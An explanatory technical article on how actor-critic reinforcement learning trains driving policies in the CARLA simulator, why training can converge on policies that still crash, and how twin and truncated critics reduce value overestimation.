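# Why driving policies trained by reinforcement learning can converge and still be unsafe

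## How a driving policy is learned with an actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions collect more reward. For driving, the program learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the car observes into steering, throttle and braking. Almost all training happens in simulators because an untrained policy drives more or less at random. Trained policies often settle at a steady level of reward but still hit other cars, run red lights or never reach the destination.

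### One simulated drive

Much of the research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets with traffic, pedestrians and weather. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017), along with three driving systems, one of them trained by reinforcement learning. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes the simulator as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms. The reinforcement learning system is old and never drove well, but it is easy to follow because its designers published every detail.

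Each episode starts with the car somewhere in town and a destination to reach. A route planner supplies only coarse commands (turn left, turn right, go straight) at intersections. About ten times per simulated second, the policy receives an observation consisting of the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, plus the car's speed, its distance to the destination, the damage it has taken and the current command. The policy then outputs an action, which consists of a steering value between −1 and 1 and throttle and brake values between 0 and 1. The simulator advances one step and returns a reward and the next observation. The episode ends when the car reaches its destination, hits an obstacle or runs out of time.

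Dosovitskiy and colleagues built the reward at each step from five terms:

$$r = -1000\,\Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in a quantity over the step, $d$ is the distance left to the goal in kilometres, $v$ the speed in km/h, $c$ the accumulated collision damage, and $s$ and $o$ the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. A car cruising at 20 km/h covers about 0.56 metres per step and gains about 0.56 points. If it drives fully onto the sidewalk, it loses 2 points, the equivalent of two metres of progress. It gets those points back when it leaves the sidewalk, because every term measures a change since the previous step. The formula has no term for red lights, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues let all three of their systems ignore traffic lights and speed limits.

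### The decision problem

This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $P$ of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A single camera frame does not fully describe the driving state, because it does not show how fast the van ahead is moving. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) note in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that the full history of observations and actions may be necessary to describe the state. They gave their networks three consecutive frames per decision, from which a network can work out velocities. Those frames still do not show a pedestrian who was hidden behind the van in all three.

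The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the drive, with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

At ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward ten seconds ahead is discounted to 37% of its full value, and one thirty seconds ahead to about 5%. The goal of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return from the start of the drive.

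The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then drives according to $\pi$. If we knew the true $Q$, we could easily improve the policy by shifting the action in each state towards one with a higher value. We don't know the true $Q$ for a city street, so a neural network called the critic estimates it. A second network, the actor, is the policy itself.

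### How the two networks train each other

The critic could wait until the end of each drive and compare its estimate with the return that actually came. Most methods use a shortcut. They take one step of experience, add the reward from that step to the critic's own estimate for the next state, and treat the sum as the right answer:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(s')$$

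The Bellman target is the reward for the current step plus the critic's discounted estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the critic values the present state and action at 50, the step earns a reward of 0.56, and the critic values the next state at 52. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $0.56 + 51.48 = 52.04$, and training moves the estimate from 50 towards 52.04 by reducing the squared difference. If a crash ends the drive, there is no next state and the target is the last reward alone. Ending an episode therefore acts as a penalty. With CARLA's 2017 reward and the same $\gamma$, a car that could have kept driving at 20 km/h loses about 56 points of discounted future reward, in addition to anything the damage term subtracts.

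Lillicrap and colleagues describe two devices that keep this from going wrong. The first is a replay buffer, a large store of past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The critic trains on random batches from the buffer because successive moments of one drive are too similar to be good training data. The second is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic (the $\theta'$ in the formula), which supplies the value on the right-hand side. If the critic being trained supplied that value, each update would also change the target it was training toward, and its estimates could diverge.

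The actor then follows the critic. For a state drawn from the buffer, the training program computes how the critic's estimate would change if the steering angle were slightly larger, or the throttle slightly lower, and alters the actor's parameters $\phi$ so that its output moves in the direction of higher value:

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right]$$

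This expression contains no reward term. In methods of this kind, reward affects the actor only through the critic, so if the critic's value estimate for cutting a corner is too high, the actor learns to cut the corner.

### Stored data, fresh data, and five algorithms

The Bellman target can be computed from a recorded step no matter who was driving. The formula needs the recorded step and the action that the current policy would take next, which the program can compute at any time. "Off-policy" methods use this property to learn from stored data, so they can reuse a single near miss in many updates. "On-policy" methods measure how well the current policy's own actions turned out. Once the policy changes, those measurements no longer describe it, so the program discards them and collects new drives.

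Lillicrap and colleagues' DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses the stored-data method just described. It has one critic and one actor, which outputs a single action for each state, and it adds random noise to the actions during training to explore. In the racing game TORCS, some of their DDPG runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others failed to produce a sensible policy.

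*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which modifies DDPG by training two critics and using the lower of their two estimates in the target. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action used to compute the target.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents SAC, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The actor therefore learns to balance earning reward against acting unpredictably. SAC learns from stored data, and most versions in use also train two critics and use the lower of their value estimates.

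TQC (truncated quantile critics) builds on SAC, but each critic predicts a spread of possible returns instead of one average. In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) used five critics that each predicted 25 values. They pooled these values and dropped the highest few, typically around 8%, before forming the target.

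PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the one method of the five that trains only on fresh data. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than its critic expected, and it uses each batch of drives for several passes before discarding it. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction per round, usually 10 or 20%.

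The review by Delavari and colleagues covers about 100 peer-reviewed papers that use CARLA, and it gives a fair idea of what researchers in the field actually run. More than 80% of the papers are model-free, meaning that the policy learns directly from experience, without a learned model that predicts how the traffic will unfold. All five algorithms above belong to that group. So does DQN (deep Q-network), which has a critic and no actor: it scores a fixed list of actions, such as "brake" or "steer slightly left", and takes the one with the highest value. A count of the papers under each heading of the review's main table looks like this:

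| Algorithm | Papers | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 20 | stored data |
| PPO | 16 | fresh data |
| SAC | 13 | stored data |
| DDPG | 12 | stored data |
| TD3 | 6 | stored data |

Delavari and colleagues call PPO the dominant model-free algorithm in autonomous driving research, but their own table does not support this, at least for CARLA. TD3 and SAC together make up about a fifth of the papers. TQC has no heading, so readers have few published results on how well policies trained with it drive.

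### How researchers score a drive

The most obvious score is the return. Others are route completion (the share of the planned route that the car covers), success rate (the share of drives that count as completed), the number of infractions such as collisions or running red lights, and the distance driven per collision. Some benchmarks combine several of these into one "driving score".

These numbers are meaningful only if the policy controls the car during the test. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (Singh, 2023) distinguishes closed-loop evaluation, where the policy controls a car in a simulator, from open-loop evaluation, which compares planned positions with the path a human driver took in a recording. In an open-loop test, a small steering error never carries the car into the next lane, because the policy's output doesn't change the recording.

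Even closed-loop results depend on how success is defined. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a test drive as a success if the car reached its goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. They recorded collisions, but a collision neither ended the drive nor stopped it from counting as a success. They compared their reinforcement learner with a modular pipeline (separate components for perception, planning and control) and with imitation learning (a network that copies about 14 hours of recorded driving). The results below are for the hardest task, navigation among cars and pedestrians in the training town.

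| | Modular pipeline | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| Km per collision with a car | 16.4 | 3.26 | 0.58 |
| Km per collision with a static object | 10.0 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Km per collision with a pedestrian | 18.9 | 6.35 | 17.8 |
| Km per stray into the opposite lane | 10.2 | 33.4 | 0.18 |

Imitation learning has the best success rate but hits other cars five times as often per kilometre as the modular pipeline, so the ranking depends on the metric. The reinforcement learner is worst on nearly every metric, but its rate of pedestrian collisions almost matches the pipeline's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large penalty for such collisions explains this, but their published reward has a single damage term for all collisions, so the explanation works only if hitting a pedestrian registers as more damage than hitting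 a car. They also trained for 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving, which they call limited, and used A3C, an older method that learns from fresh data. The figures illustrate how the metrics differ, but they should not be taken as a measure of what reinforcement learning can do today.

Of the papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, 54 report return, the most common metric. Success rate appears in 44, collision rate in 35, infractions in 18 and route completion in 12. The review does not list distance per collision among the common metrics. The reward includes a collision penalty in 72 of the papers, so at least half of those 72 do not report a collision rate.

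### What "safe" means

From here on, a safe policy means one with a low rate of harmful events in the traffic where the car will drive. None of the training formulas above includes that rate. The return counts a collision only as a penalty, added to the rewards for distance covered and lane keeping, and training averages the return over the simulator's traffic, which may differ from real traffic. A designer can add an explicit limit on the collision rate, as constrained methods do.

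A large difference in safety can make only a small difference in return. Suppose a policy receives one point per metre on a one-kilometre route, and crashes end the drive halfway along on average. A policy that crashes in one drive out of ten has an average undiscounted return of 950, while one that crashes in one drive out of a thousand has 999.5. The second policy crashes a hundredth as often, but its return is only 5% higher. For comparison, when Kuznetsov and colleagues trained TD3 repeatedly on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the standard deviation of the return between training runs was about 17% of the mean.

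## What it means for training to converge

A researcher who reports that a driving policy has converged may mean any of three things. The learning curve, which plots measured return against the amount of training, may have gone flat. The policy may have stopped changing, so that the car steers and brakes in any given situation just as it did 100,000 steps earlier. Or training may have found the policy with the highest return that any policy could earn. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy after $k$ updates, $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true average return, and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average over a limited number of test drives:

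| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Flat curve | $\hat J(\pi_k)$ moves by no more than its measurement noise |
| Settled policy | $\pi_{k+1}(s) \approx \pi_k(s)$ in the states $s$ that the car meets |
| Best policy | $J(\pi_k) \ge J(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ |

A policy can keep changing after its return curve flattens, because different ways of driving can earn the same return. A car that keeps 20 centimetres to the left of the lane centre earns as much lane-keeping reward as one 20 centimetres to the right. The policy can drift from one position to the other without moving the curve, even though one leaves less room for a cyclist at the kerb.

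A settled policy may not be the best one either. The actor follows the critic in small steps, so it stops where no small change helps. For example, a car waiting behind a parked van will hit it by creeping forward, even if it also turns the wheel a little. Pulling out fully would earn far more reward than waiting, but every small step in that direction looks worse. Random exploration sometimes gets a policy out of such a spot. A policy can also settle in the wrong place because the critic's estimates are wrong (often too high), or because the training schedule has shrunk the updates to almost nothing.

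### When the best policy is the one that crashes

Suppose the reward is 100 for a completed trip and −100 for a crash. Policy A drives briskly and crashes in 1% of its trips. Policy B never crashes, but it is slower, and a small charge for time brings its return down to 97.9. Then

$$J(A) = 0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 100 = 98, \qquad J(B) = 97.9$$

If these are the only two policies, a perfect learner converges to A. The learning curve is flat, the policy has stopped changing, and no other policy has a higher return. More data or a more accurate critic would make the learner choose A more reliably, even though A crashes.

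The obvious repair is a heavier penalty. If a crash costs $c$ points, A earns $99 - 0.01c$, and B comes out ahead once $c$ exceeds 110. But real learners choose among many more than two policies. Take one that drives as briskly as A and crashes in a fraction $p$ of its trips. It still beats B whenever

$$p < \frac{2.1}{100 + c}$$

With a penalty of 1,000, ten times the original, training still favors a policy that crashes in one trip out of 530. A heavier penalty lowers the crash rate at which brisk driving stops being worthwhile, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero as long as brisk driving earns any reward.

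The learning curve would not show whether training had reached A or B. A's return varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so an average over 100 trips has a standard error of about 2, which is twenty times the gap between A and B. Reducing the standard error to half that gap would take about 160,000 trips.

### Six algorithms in five towns

Published driving experiments show the gap between converging and driving well more directly. Delavari and colleagues note that it is unclear how researchers benchmark these algorithms, and many earlier comparisons in CARLA covered only two. *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares six: DDPG, TD3, SAC, TQC, PPO and CrossQ, a newer method that learns from stored data but doesn't use target networks.

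The policy received the front camera image after an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, had compressed it. It also received the next 15 points of the planned route, the car's own speed and controls, and the state of any traffic light within about 18 metres, so it did not have to work out a light's colour from pixels. Each algorithm trained on random routes in CARLA's Town02 for one million steps at 15 steps per second, which is about 18.5 hours of driving. The researchers then tested the policies in five towns, including Town02, on four fixed routes per town that ranged from about 150 to 930 metres.

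Five events end a drive and carry a 10-point penalty each: stopping for more than 10 seconds without a stop signal, straying more than 3 metres from the lane centre, exceeding 35 km/h, running a red light, and colliding. The penalty for a collision is therefore no greater than for a needless stop, apart from the rewards the car would have collected on the rest of the route. A drive succeeds if it finishes within 5 metres of the destination. Because a collision ends the drive, this criterion is stricter than the one used in the original CARLA experiments.

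| Algorithm | Route length completed | Success rate | Mean distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQC | 91% | 80% | 0.11 |
| SAC | 83% | 65% | 0.16 |
| TD3 | 77% | 60% | 0.19 |
| PPO | 69% | 40% | 0.20 |
| DDPG | 23% | 0% | 0.41 |
| CrossQ | 22% | 0% | 0.18 |

The researchers write that SAC "converged stably", yet it failed on 7 of the 20 routes. TD3 failed on 8. Those drives ended about 240 metres short of the destination on average, so TD3 covered 77% of the distance but succeeded on only 60% of the routes. DDPG never learned anything useful, yet its curve was also flat because it stayed at the bottom throughout training.

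The training schedule makes it even harder to infer anything from a settled policy. For every algorithm, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.0005 at the start to 0.000001 at the end. The same error signal then changes the network 500 times less, so even a bad policy will look settled. The ranking of the algorithms was also still changing late in the run. On some measures, TQC trailed SAC at intermediate checkpoints and overtook it only by the end.

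The researchers counted the five events in five more drives per route. Needless stops were the most common, followed by red-light violations. Some cars failed to start when the light turned green, and others stopped at lights that were already green. TQC and SAC had the lowest rates in every category. CrossQ's rates were 0.69 for needless stops and 0.29 for driving too fast. If these are shares of drives, they account for nearly all of its failures. CrossQ kept closer to the lane centre than TD3 did, so it would have seemed a reasonable driver if judged only on lane keeping.

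Collisions are less informative here than they would be on a busy street, because the roads were presumably empty. The researchers describe no other vehicles in their tests and list traffic of varying density and pedestrian crossings as future work. They also describe the encoder's output in terms of road lines, road surface and sidewalks. Even with no other drivers to deal with, all of these policies except TQC failed on at least a third of the routes.

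The exact ranking may not be reliable. Each success rate is a share of 20 routes, and SAC completed only one more route than TD3. If the routes were a random sample, 13 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate between about 43% and 82%, which includes the results of both TD3 and TQC. The researchers do not state how many times they trained each algorithm. They also picked each algorithm's best checkpoint between 200,000 and one million steps, which favours lucky checkpoints if they used the test routes to choose. CrossQ's zero is the hardest result to interpret. The researchers describe CrossQ as several actors and critics that check one another, but their table of network sizes leaves room for only one actor, so the result may reflect their version of the algorithm more than the algorithm itself.

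### A convergence theorem and its limits

Some researchers support their claims with a proof. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, train SAC with a reward that comes partly from vision-language models, which are networks that relate pictures to text. One of them scores how well a view of the road from above fits the sentence "The road is clear with no car accidents." The score sets a target speed, and the car earns between 0 and 1 point per step for keeping to that speed and staying in its lane. A collision brings a large penalty. For this reward $R_{\text{final}}$ they state a policy improvement guarantee:

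$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k) - \epsilon_k, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_{\text{final}}(o_t)\right]$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Each update leaves the return at least as high as before, up to an error $\epsilon_k$.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy explores enough, and that the networks approximate values stably. Huang and colleagues prove the first, which is the easiest to prove, and take the other two as standard assumptions. But those two are in doubt when a neural network learns to drive. For example, a policy that has never tried pulling out around the van has not explored enough, so the theorem does not apply to it.

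The error term matters as well. In the proof it has two parts:

$$\epsilon_k = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Pdim}(\mathcal{F})}{N_k}}\right) + \epsilon_{\text{approx}}$$

$\mathrm{Pdim}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the critic network is, and $N_k$ is the number of recorded steps used in the update. The square root shrinks as the data grow. The remaining term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the error that even the best critic of that design would make, and it does not shrink. If it equals one point of return, the inequality allows the policy to lose a point at every update, or 100 points over 100 updates. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the policies converge to a stable fixed point therefore does not follow from the inequality.

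The $J$ in the statement also leaves out the bonus for randomness, whereas the SAC theorem that the statement builds on concerns return plus that bonus. An update can raise this sum by making the car act more randomly while its return falls.

Even with these gaps closed, the theorem would be about return, and its proof requires only that the collision penalty be finite, so the penalty could be zero. Huang and colleagues ran almost exactly that experiment to test whether a policy trained with their reward would learn caution without any penalty. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and did not end the drive, while hitting another vehicle ended the drive without a penalty. At the end of training, 27% of recent drives included a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, compared with 33% and 34% under two rival rewards. That may be a real, if modest, benefit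 of their reward. But the guarantee would apply in full to this policy, even though it hit someone in more than a quarter of its drives, which averaged 865 metres.

The opposite failure, a car that barely moves, is also consistent with the theorem. One of the rival rewards in the experiments is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so a car that never moves can earn the maximum. The policy trained with this reward covered about 14 metres per drive in training and 1.5 metres in the tests.

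Training can settle on a policy that still crashes on most drives. For two of the rival rewards, both written by a language model as program code, the share of drives with a collision levelled off near 100% and did not fall meaningfully during training. The final figures were 77% and 93%. Drives in this experiment could run to 3 kilometres, so even a moderate crash rate per kilometre would produce a high share. The policy that navigated better crashed about 0.8 times per kilometre, and more training after the collision rate levelled off would not have helped.

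### The same training with a different seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It typically determines the initial weights of the networks, the exploration noise and the order of the critic's training data. Changing the seed does not change the method, so if convergence meant finding the best policy, different seeds should produce policies that perform about equally well.

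Huang and colleagues trained their system with three random seeds and tested each resulting policy on ten routes in Town 2, the training town. The success rate averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and collisions per drive averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.26. If each policy drove each route once, only one set of three results fits the collision figures: one policy never crashed, one crashed on a single route, and one crashed on five of the ten. The success rates fit 40%, 60% and 70%. All three policies had the same reward, algorithm and training town, so a team that trained only once could have ended up with any of them.

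A spread of this size makes many comparisons between methods inconclusive. The 57% is the highest success rate in the experiment, but an older hand-designed reward reached 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and three seeds are too few to show which is better. The average collision speed differs far more, 1.75 km/h against 16. When Huang and colleagues removed the front camera image from the reward calculation, success fell to 43%, which they attribute to the missing image. They trained that version only once, and 43% is within the range the full system produced across seeds. The five-point gap between SAC and TD3 in *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Urban Autonomous Driving* is smaller than either of these differences in success rate.

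Averages over random seeds help researchers judge a training method, but a car runs one policy. That policy's crash rate matters for a safety decision, and neither the average nor a flat learning curve measures it.

### New towns and new weather

Because $J$ covers only the simulator's own drives, a policy can be optimal for Town02 and still have no sensible behaviour for roads that Town02 lacks. Town02 has nine T-junctions and only single-lane roads, with no crossroads or roundabout. Town05 has 13 crossroads, up to three lanes and more than twice as many traffic lights, which stay red for 47 seconds, compared with 32 in Town02.

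In the six-algorithm comparison, all five kinds of violation were least frequent in Town02. Town05 had the most red-light violations. Town03, the only one of the five towns with a roundabout, had the highest violation rates overall, and PPO could not get through the roundabout even after a million steps. The better policies nevertheless transferred fairly well. TQC succeeded on 16 routes, at most four of them in the training town, so it completed at least 12 of the 16 routes in towns where it had not trained.

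Huang and colleagues found a much steeper drop. They also trained only in Town 2, but with 20 each of vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. The table gives success rates for their system and two other systems, VLM-RL, which uses an earlier vision-language reward, and ChatScene-PPO, which uses a reward for smooth driving.

| Reward | Town 2 (training) | Average of Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
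| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 6% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 7% |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 14% |

The ranking reverses in the new towns, where the system that did best in the training town does worst, although the differences between such low rates may be noise. Huang and colleagues stress that their system had the lowest collision speed in every new town, averaging about 5 km/h against 11 for the others. It averaged 0.29 collisions per drive there, so collisions explain only some of the failures. Most of the rest presumably ended with the car stuck or off the road, the other two conditions that stop a drive early.

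Traffic probably accounts for much of the difference between the two experiments. When Huang and colleagues varied the traffic in Town 2, ChatScene-PPO's success rate fell from 90% of routes with no vehicles to 40% with 20 vehicles and 20% with 40 vehicles. Their own system's rate fell from 70% to 57% to 33%. TQC apparently achieved its 80% on empty roads, which are closer to the no-vehicle condition than to city traffic. The experiments also differ in their routes, observations and rewards, so traffic may not be the whole explanation.

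Evidence about weather is thinner. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned driving policies fail when weather, traffic or town changes, and lists late braking in fog among the typical faults. The researchers trained SAC in one town at night, in heavy rain and fog, and report 91% success there. In Town02, success ranged from 72% to 85% depending on how they transferred the policy. In Town05, where the policy had no training, they report 100%, higher than in the training town. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile, because the driving scores for Town02 are around 200, while those for the other two towns equal route completion multiplied by an infraction factor and cannot exceed 100. The study compares towns and versions of the method, but not the same policy in clear weather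 and in fog, so its claim about weather is plausible but the effect has not been measured.

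## Errors in the critic and what twin critics correct

The actor learns only from the critic's estimates, and every estimate contains some error. The errors do harm because training moves the actor towards actions with high estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be high when its error is positive. The actor therefore drifts towards actions that the critic overrates.

Suppose a car can pass a parked van on a wide line or a narrow one, and both are truly worth 0. The critic's estimate for each line is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The higher of the two estimates is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens one time in four, so on average it is

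$$\tfrac{3}{4}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-1) = +0.5$$

Each estimate is right on average, but the estimate for the chosen line is, on average, half a point too high. With ten such actions, that average error rises to 0.998. Steering offers far more than ten actions, although nearly identical angles will have nearly identical errors.

Now add a second critic whose errors are independent of the first. If it alone scores the line that the first critic chose, the average error is 0, because its errors had no influence on the choice. TD3 takes the lower of the two scores instead. That score is +1 only if both critics err upwards on the chosen line, which has a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The average is then

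$$\tfrac{3}{8}(+1) + \tfrac{5}{8}(-1) = -0.25$$

The lower-of-two rule has replaced an overestimate of half a point with an underestimate of a quarter.

### How the bias arises and grows

A real actor doesn't compare every action and take the best. It changes its output in small steps, so it isn't obvious that the same bias appears. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under some assumptions. They compared two updates from the same starting policy. One follows the critic's estimate $Q_\theta$ and gives $\pi_{\text{approx}}$, while the other follows the true value $Q^\pi$ and gives $\pi_{\text{true}}$. If the steps are small enough,

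$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))]$$

The left inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ follows the steepest increase in the critic's estimate, and the right one because $\pi_{\text{true}}$ does the same for the true value. The middle one assumes that the critic does not underestimate the value of $\pi_{\text{true}}$'s actions on average, so the proof does not cover a critic that was too pessimistic to begin with. Together, the inequalities imply that the critic's estimate for the updated policy is at least as high as the policy's true value.

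A small bias can grow because every Bellman target contains the critic's estimate for the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues write $\delta_i$ for the gap that training leaves between the target and the estimate at step $i$, and show that

$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\right]$$

If the critic's estimate is half a point above its target at every step, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the errors add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points over a long drive. Under CARLA's 2017 reward, driving at 20 km/h indefinitely is worth about 56 points, so the error would be nearly as large as the value of the whole drive.

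To test this in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the discounted return over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were clearly too high. Using the slowly changing target network for the second estimate barely helped, because it stays too similar to the critic it copies. Two separately trained critics, each scoring the actions of the other's actor, reduced the overestimation without eliminating it. The critics shared a replay buffer and learned from each other's targets, so their errors were not independent, unlike those in the example of the van.

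### TD3 step by step

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues published TD3 in response to these measurements. The algorithm keeps six networks: an actor, two critics and a slowly changing copy of each. After every step in the simulator, the training program draws 100 recorded steps from the replay buffer.

1. It asks the copy of the actor for an action in the next state $s'$ and adds a little noise, cut off at ±0.5:

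$$\tilde a = \pi_{\phi'}(s') + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.2),\,-0.5,\,0.5\big)$$

2. It scores that action with the copies of both critics and puts the lower score in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',\tilde a)$$

3. It moves both critics towards this one target by reducing $(y - Q_{\theta_i}(s,a))^2$, averaged over the batch.

4. On every second round, it updates the actor as DDPG does, using the first critic alone, and moves each copy 0.5% of the way towards its original:

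$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.005\,\theta + 0.995\,\theta'$$

In the worked example of a Bellman target near the start, a reward of 0.56 and a next-state estimate of 52 gave a target of 52.04. If the second critic's estimate is 47, TD3's target is 0.56 + 0.99 × 47 = 47.09.

Adding noise to the target action reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic mistakenly gives a steering value of 0.30 a very high estimate, while 0.25 and 0.35 get ordinary ones. DDPG's actor can settle exactly on 0.30. With noise, the target averages over neighbouring values, so the peak loses most of its influence. The noise also lowers the value of actions that leave little margin. Passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare gets a lower value if a slight change of steering would hit them, provided the critic has learned that hitting a cyclist is bad.

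Delaying the actor's updates gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor follows them. Fujimoto and colleagues examined why this helps, using the Hopper simulation task. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged even without slowly changing copies of the critic. When the policy was also learning, fast-changing copies made the estimates diverge, because an inaccurate critic produced a worse policy, which in turn made the critic's estimates less accurate.

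They also removed each technique in turn. The figures below are average returns from ten training runs of one million steps on four simulated robots.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No lower-of-two target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| No target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| No delay of the actor | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |

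The lower-of-two target matters most on three of the four robots. Removing it reduces the return on Ant by 80% but slightly raises the return on HalfCheetah. The highest return on HalfCheetah, 10,307, came from a variant that overestimated about as badly as DDPG where Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation. Reducing overestimation usually raises return, but not on every task.

### The same error in SAC and TQC

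SAC uses the same lower-of-two rule with its bonus for randomness added:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big), \qquad a'\sim\pi(s')$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the value of randomness relative to reward. SAC's actor already samples its actions from a distribution, so the target needs no extra noise. In the usual version, the actor also trains on the lower of the two critics' estimates, whereas TD3's actor trains on the first critic only.

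The size of this correction depends on how far apart the two critics happen to be, and a designer cannot easily adjust it. TQC makes it adjustable, because the designer chooses how many of the critics' 125 pooled predictions to drop. If the program drops the top 10, it builds a target from each of the other 115, sorted from lowest to highest:

$$y_j = r + \gamma\big(z_{(j)} - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,115$$

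Each critic then learns to match the spread of these targets. Dropping more predictions makes the estimates more pessimistic, and the right number to drop varies by task. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, dropped some predictions when training walking robots. They dropped none in navigation tasks with rare rewards, because dropping too many can slow learning there.

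TQC's critics do not capture rare events. Each critic's 25 predictions represent evenly spaced points between the 2nd and the 98th percentile of the return. If 1% of drives from some state end in a crash, the drive at the 2nd percentile still ends without one, so even 25 exactly correct predictions would not reflect the danger. The crash affects these values only in states close enough to it that its probability exceeds 2%.

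### Whether better estimates make driving safer

Measurements on robots support the claim that twin critics improve value estimates, and returns are mostly higher too. The CARLA comparison of six algorithms also found a large difference in performance. DDPG completed none of the test routes, while TD3, SAC and TQC completed at least 60%. But better estimates lead to safer driving only if the reward ranks safe driving above unsafe driving and the estimates are also good in dangerous situations.

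In the previous section's example, the brisk policy A, which sometimes crashes, scores 0.1 points higher on the reward than the careful policy B. A perfect critic would always rank A first, but a critic with errors of a few points would rank B first nearly half the time.

Fujimoto and colleagues describe both the lower-of-two rule and the target noise as "safer", because the rule favours states whose value estimates vary little and the noise favours actions that still work when slightly disturbed. However, their experiments measured only return. For a fixed action in the van example, the lower of two estimates averages −0.5 if the errors are ±1 and −1.5 if they are ±3, so the rule does penalise uncertainty. But it can do so only where the two critics disagree, and both train on the same recorded steps. If the buffer holds almost no examples of a child running into the road, both critics will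 extrapolate from ordinary driving and may produce similar estimates that miss the danger.

Even a few examples do not help much. If 20 of a million stored steps come just before a pedestrian steps out, a random batch of 100 contains one of them about once in 500 updates. Large errors in those states barely affect the average error that training reduces. They would also be hard to see in an average over 10,000 states, which Fujimoto and colleagues used to measure bias. If the estimates for ten of the 10,000 states were 100 points too high, the average would rise by only 0.1.

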